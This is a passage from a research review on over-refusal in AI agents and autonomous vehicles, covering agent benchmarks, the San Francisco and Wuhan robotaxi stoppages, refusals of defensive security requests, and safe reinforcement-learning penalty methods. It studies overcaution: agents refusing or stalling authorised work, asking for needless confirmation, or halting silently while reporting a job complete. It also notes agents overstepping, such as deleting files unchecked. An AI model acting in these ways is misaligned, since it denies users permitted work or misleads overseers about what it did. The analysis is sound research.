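Researchers studied over-refusal in chat before they studied it in agents. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) combines safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, with a smaller number of unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to far more prompts. Models that rejected more of its toxic prompts also tended to reject more of its harmless ones.

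A chatbot that refuses has withheld one answer, but an agent can give up at any point in a task. Suppose a customer asks an agent to move a flight from Monday to Tuesday. The agent might

- refuse at once, which leaves the Monday booking in place;
- cancel Monday's flight and then stop, which leaves the customer with no flight at all;
- book Tuesday's flight but leave out the passport number because it looks sensitive;
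- ask for a confirmation that the customer has already given.

Only an immediate refusal is equivalent to the null policy. An agent that stops halfway may leave things worse than if it had never started, so stopping is not always safe.

Benchmarks differ in how they score needless questions. Jia and colleagues count a request for confirmation as a safe alternative to a risky action, and the agents in ForesightSafety-SAGE offered some safe alternative in 85.3% of episodes. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues count unsupported restrictions as over-refusal if they seriously interfere with a legitimate task. An agent that keeps asking for permission it already has could therefore be penalized on BLINDSPOT for behavior that earns credit on ForesightSafety-SAGE.

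*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to stop. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is clear and feasible, so the agent should do it. The other has a single change that makes going ahead wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In 63% of the pairs, the agent can spot the problem from the request or the list of tools, for instance because a detail is missing or two instructions conflict. In the rest, it discovers the problem only while working, such as when a tool fails or two records disagree.

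An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent acting at random would pass at most a quarter of pairs on average. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and 13 passed fewer than half.

An agent can also fail a pair by acting when it should have stopped, so these low scores do not by themselves show over-caution. Liu and colleagues describe agents that acted first and refused too late. One cancelled a flight and declined to continue only after finding that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. More caution at the start would have kept the booking, which was already lost by the time the agent refused. Liu and colleagues also found that the ability to judge when to stop was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so better problem-solving alone may not correct either mistake.

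### Risky-looking work that the user has authorised

AgentBoundary shows more directly how much permitted work agents leave undone. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models and three agent programs on 1,000 sets of four matched tasks. These are some of the results:

| Agent | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Safety on routine-looking forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
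| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 28.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on the forbidden tasks and completed twice as many of the authorised ones. GPT-5.5 therefore gave up work that another agent completed at the same measured level of safety. This comparison is like that of return and cost in the robot experiments, with task completion in place of return.

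Comparing the two versions of Qwen3.8-27B helps separate caution from lack of skill, because developers typically make "uncensored" models by removing the tendency to refuse. The uncensored version completed 90.2% of the risky-looking authorised tasks, compared with 37.1% for the ordinary one. Unless the alteration also made the model more skilled, caution explains most of the ordinary version's failures. But the uncensored version did much worse on the forbidden tasks, so simply removing refusals would not be a good remedy.

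The program that runs a model also affects how many authorised tasks it completes. Codex and OpenClaw both ran GPT-5.5 on the same tasks with the same tools, but OpenClaw completed 8.5 percentage points more of the authorised tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to OpenClaw's instructions, which tell the model to keep using tools until the task is finished.

Language models simulate the tools and score the results. Human and automatic scores for helpfulness were within one point of each other in 91% of comparisons. But the scale runs only from 0 to 3 and an agent passes with a 2, so a one-point difference can turn a pass into a failure.

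### Whether safer models over-refuse more

Jia and colleagues measured over-refusal and unsafe behaviour in the same 2,688 episodes of ForesightSafety-SAGE. They tested 12 models on seven scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk. Each model ran every scenario twice, once with a message expressing trust in the agent and once with a warning about prohibited actions. Another language model played a user who pressed the agent for up to four turns to overstep its authority.

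In one scenario, the agent has to list old files that might be worth deleting, and the simulated user then urges it to delete a batch without checking. The safe course is to give the user the list and ask which files to remove before deleting any. Refusing to make the list would be an over-refusal.

| Model | Unsafe episodes | Full or partial completion | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
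| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 52.2% | 25.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.1% | 62.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 45.1% | 33.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 26.3% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.9% | 16.5% | 1.8% |
| All 12 models | 53.6% | 36.6% | 8.7% |

The safer models over-refused more. The rank correlation between rates of unsafe behaviour and over-refusal, calculated from the results for all 12 models, is about −0.87, where −1 would mean the two rankings are exact opposites. Without the two Claude models, it is still about −0.78.

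The safer models also completed more tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between unsafe behaviour and completion. One likely reason is that overstepping often ruins the task. For example, an agent fails if it deletes files when the user asked for a list to choose from. Over-refusal was common enough to matter in the Claude models, but on these tasks unsafe compliance probably reduced completion more.

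Many of the over-refusals were also mild. Claude Haiku 4.5 over-refused in 58 of its 224 episodes but failed to offer a safe alternative in only six, so in at least 52 of the 58 it still proposed something useful, such as preparing a plan for the user to approve.

The over-refusal rates are uncertain because they rely on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, to judge whether a safe way forward had been available. To check the criterion, pairs of people labelled 160 episodes from the main evaluation, and the two people in each pair agreed on over-refusal 83.1% of the time. This does not measure how often people agreed with the judge. Chance could also account for much of the agreement, because over-refusal is rare. Two people who each flagged 8.7% of episodes at random would agree about 84% of the time. The annotators may have flagged a larger share, in which case chance would explain less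 of their agreement.

BLINDSPOT reaches the opposite conclusion. Asif and colleagues ran 13 models through conversations that averaged 14.7 turns, in which a simulated user adapted to the agent's replies. They also wrote "safe twins" of the attacks, which are matched tasks that the rules permit. The full set contains more than 2,500 conversations from 35 scenarios.

| Model | Unsafe completion | Safe twins completed | Safe twins over-refused |
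|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 95% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 74% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 98% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 85% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 70% | 29% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 62% | 32% |

On this benchmark, the less safe models mostly over-refused more. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between unsafe completion and overall over-refusal rate is about +0.87. The main exception is Claude Opus 4.6, which was among the safest models but over-refused more than several less safe ones.

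If models differ mainly in how much risk they tolerate, the safer ones will refuse more tasks, both safe and unsafe, as happens when a designer raises the hazard penalty λ. If they differ mainly in how well they distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones, the better ones will refuse fewer permitted actions and take fewer forbidden ones. A robot improves in the same way when its estimates of hazards become more accurate.

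This doesn't explain why the same models behaved so differently on the two benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B was unsafe in 92.9% of episodes in ForesightSafety-SAGE and 7% in BLINDSPOT, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was unsafe in 3.6% and 41%, respectively. BLINDSPOT's longer conversations might account for Haiku's higher rate there, since every model's rate of unsafe completion rose as the conversation went on, but they can't account for Llama's lower one. The two benchmarks also have different rules, scenarios and judges, so the ranking of models may depend heavily on how the tests are built.

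BLINDSPOT's numbers also warrant some caution. Llama-3.3-70B completed 98% of the safe twins and over-refused 9%. These add up to 107%, so they can't both be shares of the same tasks if each task has only one outcome. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

AgentBoundary falls between the two. Across its 17 agents, the rank correlation between completing authorised tasks and safety on forbidden ones is about −0.2, so safer agents tended to complete slightly fewer authorised tasks. The three benchmarks don't support a general rule that safer agents over-refuse more, so developers have to measure over-refusal separately from safety.

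### Earlier refusals in the conversation

An agent's caution can change without retraining, because a language model's behavior depends on the whole conversation so far. Sun and colleagues tested whether past refusals make new ones more likely. They began conversations with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the agents ordinary tasks. The table shows how many of the ordinary tasks the agents refused.

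| Model | No earlier refusals | 5 earlier refusals | 20 earlier refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal rose from zero to about one in seven ordinary tasks. The model and the tasks did not change, so the added history must have caused the increase. Qwen3-30B-A3B was almost unaffected, but this does not show better judgement in general, because on AgentHarm the same kind of history cut its safety rate from 63% to 22%, while most of the other models became safer.

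The refusals also made some agents worse at using tools. Llama-3.1-8B lost about 20 percentage points on API-Bank, a test of whether an agent calls the right tool with the right inputs. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues filled the history with ordinary requests and replaced the agent's replies with agreeable sentences such as "Sure, I can help", without any tool calls. The same model's score fell even further, from 78.9% to 50.4%. The loss after refusals may therefore have less to do with caution than with seeing earlier requests answered in plain text, which seems to teach the agent to stop using its tools whether the text is a refusal or a promise to help.

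All seven models became safer when they first completed 20 ordinary tasks with their tools. Their safety rates on later harmful requests rose by between 9 and 52 percentage points, while their average scores on two tool-use tests hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate rose from 5.7% to 57.8%, and its score on API-Bank, one of the tool-use tests, rose from 79.6% to 87.3%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the earlier tasks make the model behave more like a careful agent, though they did not test this explanation directly.

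Giving agents an explicit option to stop can also make them safer with little loss of helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, instructed agents to quit when they were not confident that they could continue safely. They tested 12 models on ToolEmu, a set of simulated tools designed to expose risky behaviour. Average safety rose by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, while average helpfulness fell by 0.03.

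Their result is good evidence that more caution need not reduce performance much on tasks that contain real risks, where quitting is often the right decision. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work. In the refusal-history experiment, the damage appeared on tasks the agent had no reason to refuse. A fair test of selective quitting would give the same instruction to agents doing harmless tasks that look risky, such as those in AgentBoundary.

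### Tracing a refusal to its cause

In the robot experiments, researchers could change λ, retrain the agent and watch it slow down or stop. Only the companies that build commercial models can run such experiments on them. Outsiders generally don't know what instructions the judges had, how heavily training penalised mistaken refusals, or whether it used an explicit harm score. When GPT-5.5 fails to complete an authorised task, a benchmark result can be evidence that the model was too cautious, but not that a penalty weight was set too high.

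Instructions and earlier tasks can affect a model's safety rate as much as a change in training. Llama-3.3-70B's safety rate on harmful requests at the start of a conversation rose from 23.6% to 60.6%, without retraining, when Sun and colleagues added two sentences to its standing instructions telling it to prioritise safety and refuse harmful requests. Placing ten ordinary tasks before the harmful request, also without retraining, raised the rate almost as much, to 59.7%.

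Adding structure to an agent's instructions can also cause over-refusal. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 follow MOSAIC's sequence of planning, checking and acting, the models' recorded refusals of harmless tasks rose from zero to 19% and 24%. The zeros may partly reflect how the researchers counted refusals, because neither model had any recorded refusals of harmful tasks beforehand. But a company that adds such a check to its product could easily blame the model for refusals caused by the added instructions.

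Borderline cases add to the difficulty because people disagree about what the agent should have done. In the human check of ForesightSafety-SAGE, two annotators agreed on whether an episode was safe 80% of the time. Individual annotators' verdicts matched those of GPT-5.4, the main judge, 78.1% of the time. If one annotator considers an action safe and another considers it forbidden, they will also disagree about whether declining it was over-refusal.

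Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated environments can't fully reproduce unreliable tools, ambiguous surroundings or the pressure to finish a job. Agents may have better reasons to hesitate in real settings than in simulated ones, and hesitation may also do more harm when somebody is waiting for the result.

Researchers could establish the effect of an implicit weight by training several copies of an open model on the same tasks, changing only how strongly the judge's instructions penalise a needless refusal, and testing every copy on matched permitted and forbidden tasks. This would be the language-model equivalent of the sweeps over λ. The comparisons of MOSAIC, AgentAlign and the two-sided corrector do not isolate the weight's effect because each also changed the training data, the training method or the program around the agent.

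## Deployed vehicles and assistants: what stopping costs

An agent that stops needlessly in a simulation only lowers its own score, but a driverless car or an AI assistant that does so in daily use can harm other people, including some who never asked for its help. A common design principle is that a machine should stop when in doubt, and whether this is right depends partly on how much harm needless stops cause.

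### The case for stopping

Once a machine halts, it does no new harm, and its operators can inspect, repair and restart it. If it instead carries on while confused, it may do irreversible harm.

Some AI safety researchers would make inaction an always acceptable default for advanced systems. A system that rated all its other options poorly would do nothing, or pause and ask a person for guidance. Among researchers who want systems to act only within a guaranteed limit on catastrophic risk, some expect that such a system would most likely fail by freezing. They think it could still do some valuable work, such as installing solar panels without harming animals or damaging existing structures.

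The argument assumes that waiting does no harm, or at least much less than a wrong action, so its cost, C₀, is close to zero. If waiting has a higher cost than acting and also achieves less, acting scores better no matter how large the penalty weight λ is.

Critics who have real-time control in mind see no reason to give inaction special status. A controller has to issue a command many times a second, and leaving a lever alone is one of the possible commands. These critics would have the machine compare the expected harm of every option, including inaction.

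Defenders of the default concede that paralysis would be a serious failure if an AI system ran an electricity grid and had to stop a cascading blackout before any person could step in. They propose leaving people or simpler machines in charge of such systems for now. They also regard a stalled train as an everyday danger, unlike the irreversible catastrophes the default is meant to prevent.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about where people will use these machines. Driverless cars are a good test because a stopped car is harmless when parked but can cause harm in the middle of an intersection.

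### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark. Many robotaxis belonging to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped before intersections and others in the middle of them, where drivers had to swerve around the cars.

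Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote employee before it goes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller outages.

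The same rule can fail abruptly once cars send questions faster than employees can answer them. Suppose 20 employees each answer two questions a minute, or 40 in total. If cars send 30 questions a minute, none waits long. If a blackout raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a question will wait five minutes.

These invented numbers illustrate how a car can become over-cautious without any change in its program. One car that pauses for a few seconds at a broken light barely delays other drivers. When hundreds pause at once, each waits longer and blocks more traffic, so C₀ rises for all of them. A designer who tested the rule only on single cars or in small outages would have greatly underestimated C₀.

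The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars, because Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* gives the size of Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet as only "more than 800" cars. A local outlet, The Voice of San Francisco, reports almost 1,600 stoppages, or about two per car. That is roughly one stoppage for every four of the 7,000 dark signals crossed. The ratio is only a guide, since a car that waited ten minutes and then crossed could appear in both counts, and some cars may have stopped elsewhere.

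### Who paid for the stops

According to SFCTA, at least three of the stalled cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car by hand, and the city's first responders moved at least two.

Getting the cars moved was also slow. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's telephone line for first responders. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, resorted to texting Waymo's co-chief executive, and told her at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire truck from reaching an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle story. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., two hours after telling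 the Chronicle that it was still operating, and resumed the next day.

Waymo also stopped cars by pausing the service, which did much less damage. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The assumption that inaction does no harm is roughly true for a car in a parking space. The trouble came from cars that could stop only by staying where they were.

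William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo by arguing that the cars could have cleared the jams if the company had let them drive without the extra check. His argument implies that the check made them over-cautious. Waymo's remedy also suggests this, since the company began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that a car at a dark light could take an outage into account and proceed "more decisively".

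Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would shorten the wait for remote help, but only for cars that can reach them. The blackout also knocked out cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. An earthquake could do the same across a larger area, and a car that needs permission to move would then be stuck no matter how many staff were available. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

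Complaints continued after the changes. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Waymo cars made a traffic jam worse on 4 July 2026, and that Lurie asked the state what it could do. This is weak evidence about whether the December fixes worked, because holiday traffic is a different problem from dark signals.

### Four months off the road in Wuhan

A second mass stop, in China, tested the further claim that operators can simply restart a halted machine. At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports of robotaxis stopping in traffic. More than 100 cars run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries.

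During an outage in Wuhan, some of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were too frightened to get out. One passenger's screen said help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Local media reported that some people stayed in their cars for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

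*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives a more specific explanation. According to the commentary, the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a "minimal-risk" strategy, a fallback for when a car can't continue normally. In this case the fallback was to stop on the spot, and several rear-end collisions followed. If this account is right, the stops themselves caused new harm, though driving on after such a fault might have caused more. But it is a commentator's account, and the police had announced only a preliminary finding.

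Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan the next day. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that cars returned in August, mostly in outlying districts with simpler traffic. In early September the company had still not published the cause. The stop on the road had lasted a few hours, but the service was down for four months. San Francisco's robotaxis were back within a day.

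China has since drafted a mandatory national standard that deals with this kind of failure. According to 凤凰网, the draft requires a car that loses its connection or its remote helpers to carry out a reasonable manoeuvre using its own systems, and forbids leaving the problem to remote staff. For instance, a car whose sensors still work could leave the middle lane before it stops.

### Refusals of defensive security work

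The harm from an assistant's refusal is harder to see than the harm from a stopped vehicle, which holds up traffic. Computer security is one field where researchers have looked for it, because defenders often have to ask the same questions as attackers. For example, someone cleaning an infected server and someone writing malware both need to know how a malicious program survives a restart.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024, so current assistants may behave quite differently.

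| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak points before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

The highest refusal rate, 43.8%, is for system hardening requests only, and the overall rate is less than a third of that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of all requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

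Campbell and colleagues also defined refusal broadly. They searched the replies for typical phrases and counted flat refusals, suggestions to consult a professional, and generic advice without usable detail. A student who gets a vague answer loses time but may still learn something, so some of the 12.2% is closer to a vehicle taking a needless detour than to one freezing.

Campbell and colleagues attribute many refusals to alarming vocabulary. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of requests without them, and Campbell and colleagues call the two groups equivalent in meaning. But the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of requests contained such words, so the second group was probably just all the other requests. The requests with alarming words may also have asked for more dangerous things. They account for fewer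 than 40 of the 291 refusals by the same arithmetic, so most refusals must have had another trigger.

A further test supports this. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the alarming words and any claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled a harmful one, whatever its wording.

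### When permission makes refusal more likely

The models refused more often when a request claimed that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of the others. Among requests that contained alarming words, the refusal rate was 50.0% with a claim of authorisation and 28.7% without one.

Students may have mentioned their authority mainly when a request sounded bad, which would produce the same pattern even if the models ignored the claim. Campbell and colleagues therefore reworded refused requests to remove the claim of authority, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but a language model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. If they resubmitted only the refused requests, some would have succeeded without any rewording. Resubmitting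 them unchanged would show how much of the fall was due to chance.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to discount claims of authority because attackers make them too. This is partly reasonable, since anyone can type that they are on the blue team and the model can't check. Campbell and colleagues answer that permissions in real security work are explicit and on record, so a model should be able to rely on them. To do so, it would need to receive them through a channel that an attacker can't imitate, unlike a sentence in the request.

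*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) instead rates the request itself on five properties: how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how much risk that attack carries, how much the answer would help a defender, how often legitimate users ask for such things, and how technically complex the request is. The third and fourth account for what users lose when a model refuses. A policy based only on the first two treats refusal as harmless, the same assumption that failed at the intersections in San Francisco.

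Inaction harms a security team under attack because the intruder keeps working. The team also gains little from a model's refusals if, as Campbell and colleagues argue, attackers can switch to a model without such restrictions. That argument is weaker for unskilled attackers, who may not know how to find or run such a model.

A person whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent may be unable to do either, and might leave a system exposed while reporting the job as complete. This is a prediction, since they did not test agents. Refusal rates don't measure this kind of harm, and a stop that nobody notices can do more damage than an open refusal. The AgentAbstain benchmark by Liu and colleagues also doesn't count a silent halt after partial work as a correct decision to stop. The agent must refuse openly or ask for clarification.

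### Judging stops from the outside

People in the street can see a blocked ambulance, but not the collision that a cautious car avoided. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation into the cars' effects on emergency services and other road users. It reports that Waymo's data suggest its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. This benefit comes from the cars' driving as a whole, so the data don't show how many injuries the confirmation checks prevented, or whether the cars would have been just as safe without them.

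Waymo could use its own records to estimate whether its cars' requests for confirmation were worth the delay. Each request presumably includes the move the car was planning. If remote staff approved nearly all of those moves, the checks added a lot of delay and little safety. If staff often overruled the car, the requests were justified, and the problem was that too few people were available to answer them.

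Outsiders also can't count the stops reliably. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that nearly three weeks after the blackout, Waymo still would not give the number of stalled cars or a timeline. Until the city held a hearing in March, the public evidence was largely videos. People film a car stuck in an intersection more readily than one that hesitates for 20 seconds and moves on, so videos make the typical stop look more severe than it is and undercount stops overall. Refusals are even harder to count, because usually only the user and the company have a record of each one. Campbell and colleagues could count them only because they had the logs of a competition.

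Even a complete count of the stops would not show why they happened. The San Francisco stops seem to have come from a rule about when to ask for help, overloaded staff and perhaps lost phone signals, while those in Wuhan seem to have begun with a fault that triggered a fallback rule. Nothing in either case suggests that the hazard penalty λ was badly chosen. Reports also disagree about which rule stopped Waymo's cars. FintecDaily describes them as making a minimal-risk stop required by local regulations, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account that they were waiting for an answer to a request for help.

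These failures have different causes and need different remedies. Lowering a penalty weight would not have helped a car in Wuhan that had lost its connection, and hiring more remote staff would not help a student whose assistant had learned to treat the word "authorised" as a warning sign.

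## Methods that cap caution or guarantee minimum performance

Penalties cause only some needless stops, as the robotaxis showed. When a penalty is the cause, the designer can try to limit the agent's caution by restricting the penalty or setting a minimum level of performance. The reliability of such a limit depends on how it was established. A proven limit holds wherever the proof's assumptions do, but a setting tuned on one group of tasks may fail on another, and a good experimental result on one robot doesn't guarantee the same result on another.

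### Capping the penalty weight

A designer can find a cap by raising λ until the agent loses too much of its return. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* does this on training tasks, where the cap λ_max is the largest tested weight up to which the agent keeps more than 75% of its return at λ = 0. Suppose a sweep gives these invented results:

| λ | Return | Share of the return at λ = 0 | Episodes over the cost limit |
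|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 19 | 95% | 34% |
| 1 | 18 | 90% | 25% |
| 3 | 16 | 80% | 15% |
| 10 | 12 | 60% | 14% |
| 30 | 15.5 | 78% | 16% |

The cap on λ is 3. The agent also keeps more than 75% of its return at λ = 30, but its return has already dropped below that threshold at λ = 10. In this sweep the cap barely reduces safety, since λ = 10 would prevent only one more violation per hundred episodes. The rule depends only on return, so the cap would still be 3 if λ = 10 had prevented every violation.

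For a car-like robot looking for a goal, the real sweep gave a cap of 10. The weight of 0.3 mentioned earlier comes from a second, stricter rule, which the paper used to choose a fixed λ for comparison. Among the weights whose return is not clearly below the return at λ = 0, this rule selects the one with the fewest violations. In the invented sweep, it would select λ = 1 if differences of up to 2.5 points could be due to chance. No tested weight met the second rule for the car-like robot, but 0.3 came closest.

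The agents in this study adapt to a new task without any retraining, by taking the record of their earlier attempts as input. λ starts at zero and changes after each episode:

λ_new = λ_old + λ_max × (episode cost − budget)/(largest budget in training),

with the result kept between 0 and λ_max. The car-like robot's largest budget was 50, so an episode that goes 10 over budget raises its λ by 2. A higher λ makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. The table compares the same trained networks on new tasks, with λ held at zero and with λ adapting. Return in the two goal tasks is the success rate.

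| Task | Cap | Return, λ = 0 | Return, adaptive λ | Episodes over budget, λ = 0 | Episodes over budget, adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with a hidden goal | 1 | 0.877 | 0.832 | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Goal, point robot | 30 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Goal, car-like robot | 10 | 0.506 | 0.461 | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 10 | 220.9 | 218.5 | 18.2% | 15.8% |
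| Ant, speed limit | 30 | 289.0 | 286.4 | 21.0% | 18.4% |

Every agent kept at least 91% of its return. The cap may have contributed little to this, because the average λ peaked at only 25% to 46% of the cap on the training tasks. There is also no proof that the 75% figure holds on new tasks. It came from training tasks, and in the grid world and the goal tasks, the training layouts had goals and hazards mostly near the centre, while the test layouts had them near the edges.

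The agents also remained fairly unsafe, exceeding their budgets in 14% to 18% of episodes. The paper proves that, for the same history, raising λ never raises the predicted cost of the next action. Real costs can still rise because the prediction covers only one step, and different actions lead to different situations. For Ant, the adaptive λ made violations rarer but raised the average cost from 3.54 to 4.08. In the sweep for the car-like robot, some higher weights below the cap led to more violations, so a lower cap doesn't always mean less safety.

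A more basic weakness of the 75% rule is that it measures performance against an agent without a penalty, which may earn much of its return by running through hazards. In the opening example, the delivery robot earns 10 by driving straight across and 7 by going the long way round. The long way keeps only 70% of the unpenalised return, so the rule excludes every penalty weight that would make the robot take it. If the designer intended a cost limit of zero, the rule would exclude the only useful route that meets it.

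### Penalties that respond to observed cost

Designers can also let caution fall again once the agent has proved safe. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents that learn a model of their surroundings and plan inside it. The model may be wrong, so their method, CAP, adds a penalty for uncertainty to every predicted cost:

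cost used in planning = predicted cost + κ × uncertainty.

After each episode, CAP updates κ with the gradient rule described for λ, so the planner has more freedom to try unfamiliar actions when the real cost stays below the limit.

In a small grid world, the uncertainty about a move can be measured as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has made that move from the same cell. With a weight of κ = 1 on this uncertainty, a move the agent has tried four times gets an extra penalty of 0.5, and one it has tried 100 times gets 0.1. A large κ can therefore keep the agent cautious, because the agent avoids unfamiliar moves and never gathers the experience that would lower their penalties.

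Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty keeps every policy used during training within the cost limit, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is for problems with finitely many states and actions, and the uncertainty term it requires is

√(|S| ln(4K|S||A|/δ) / (8n)),

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and K the number of training episodes. Their grid worlds had 64 cells, and training had 30 rounds of 500 steps. If there were four possible moves and the agent spread its steps evenly, it would have tried each move from each cell about 59 times by the end. With K = 30 and δ = 0.05, the term would still be about 1.3, although the real cost of a step was at most 1.

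The proof therefore relies on extreme caution to guarantee safety. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy that satisfies the inflated limit, so they replace the formula with an adjustable κ, which removes the guarantee. CAP still had no violations in 100 randomly generated grid worlds and came close to the best possible return. Agents with κ fixed at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 had lower returns and some violations, probably because a value that was too small for one world was too large for another.

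In two larger simulations, one of a running HalfCheetah and one of a racing car that works from images, fixing κ at 10 prevented the agent from learning to earn reward. The planner's selection rule probably explains this. The planner samples many action sequences and normally keeps those with the highest reward among the ones that meet the cost limit. If too few meet it, the planner keeps the sequences with the lowest cost, regardless of reward. At κ = 10, the estimated cost of nearly every unfamiliar sequence may have exceeded the limit, so reward would have had almost no influence. CPO's recovery phase can trap an agent in much the same way.

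With an adaptive κ, the agents did learn. PPO-Lagrangian, the comparison here, doesn't learn a model. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps.

| Task and cost limit | Method | Training steps | Return | Cost | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 152 | CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah, 152 | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108 |
| Car racing, 0 | CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
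| Car racing, 0 | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101.3 |

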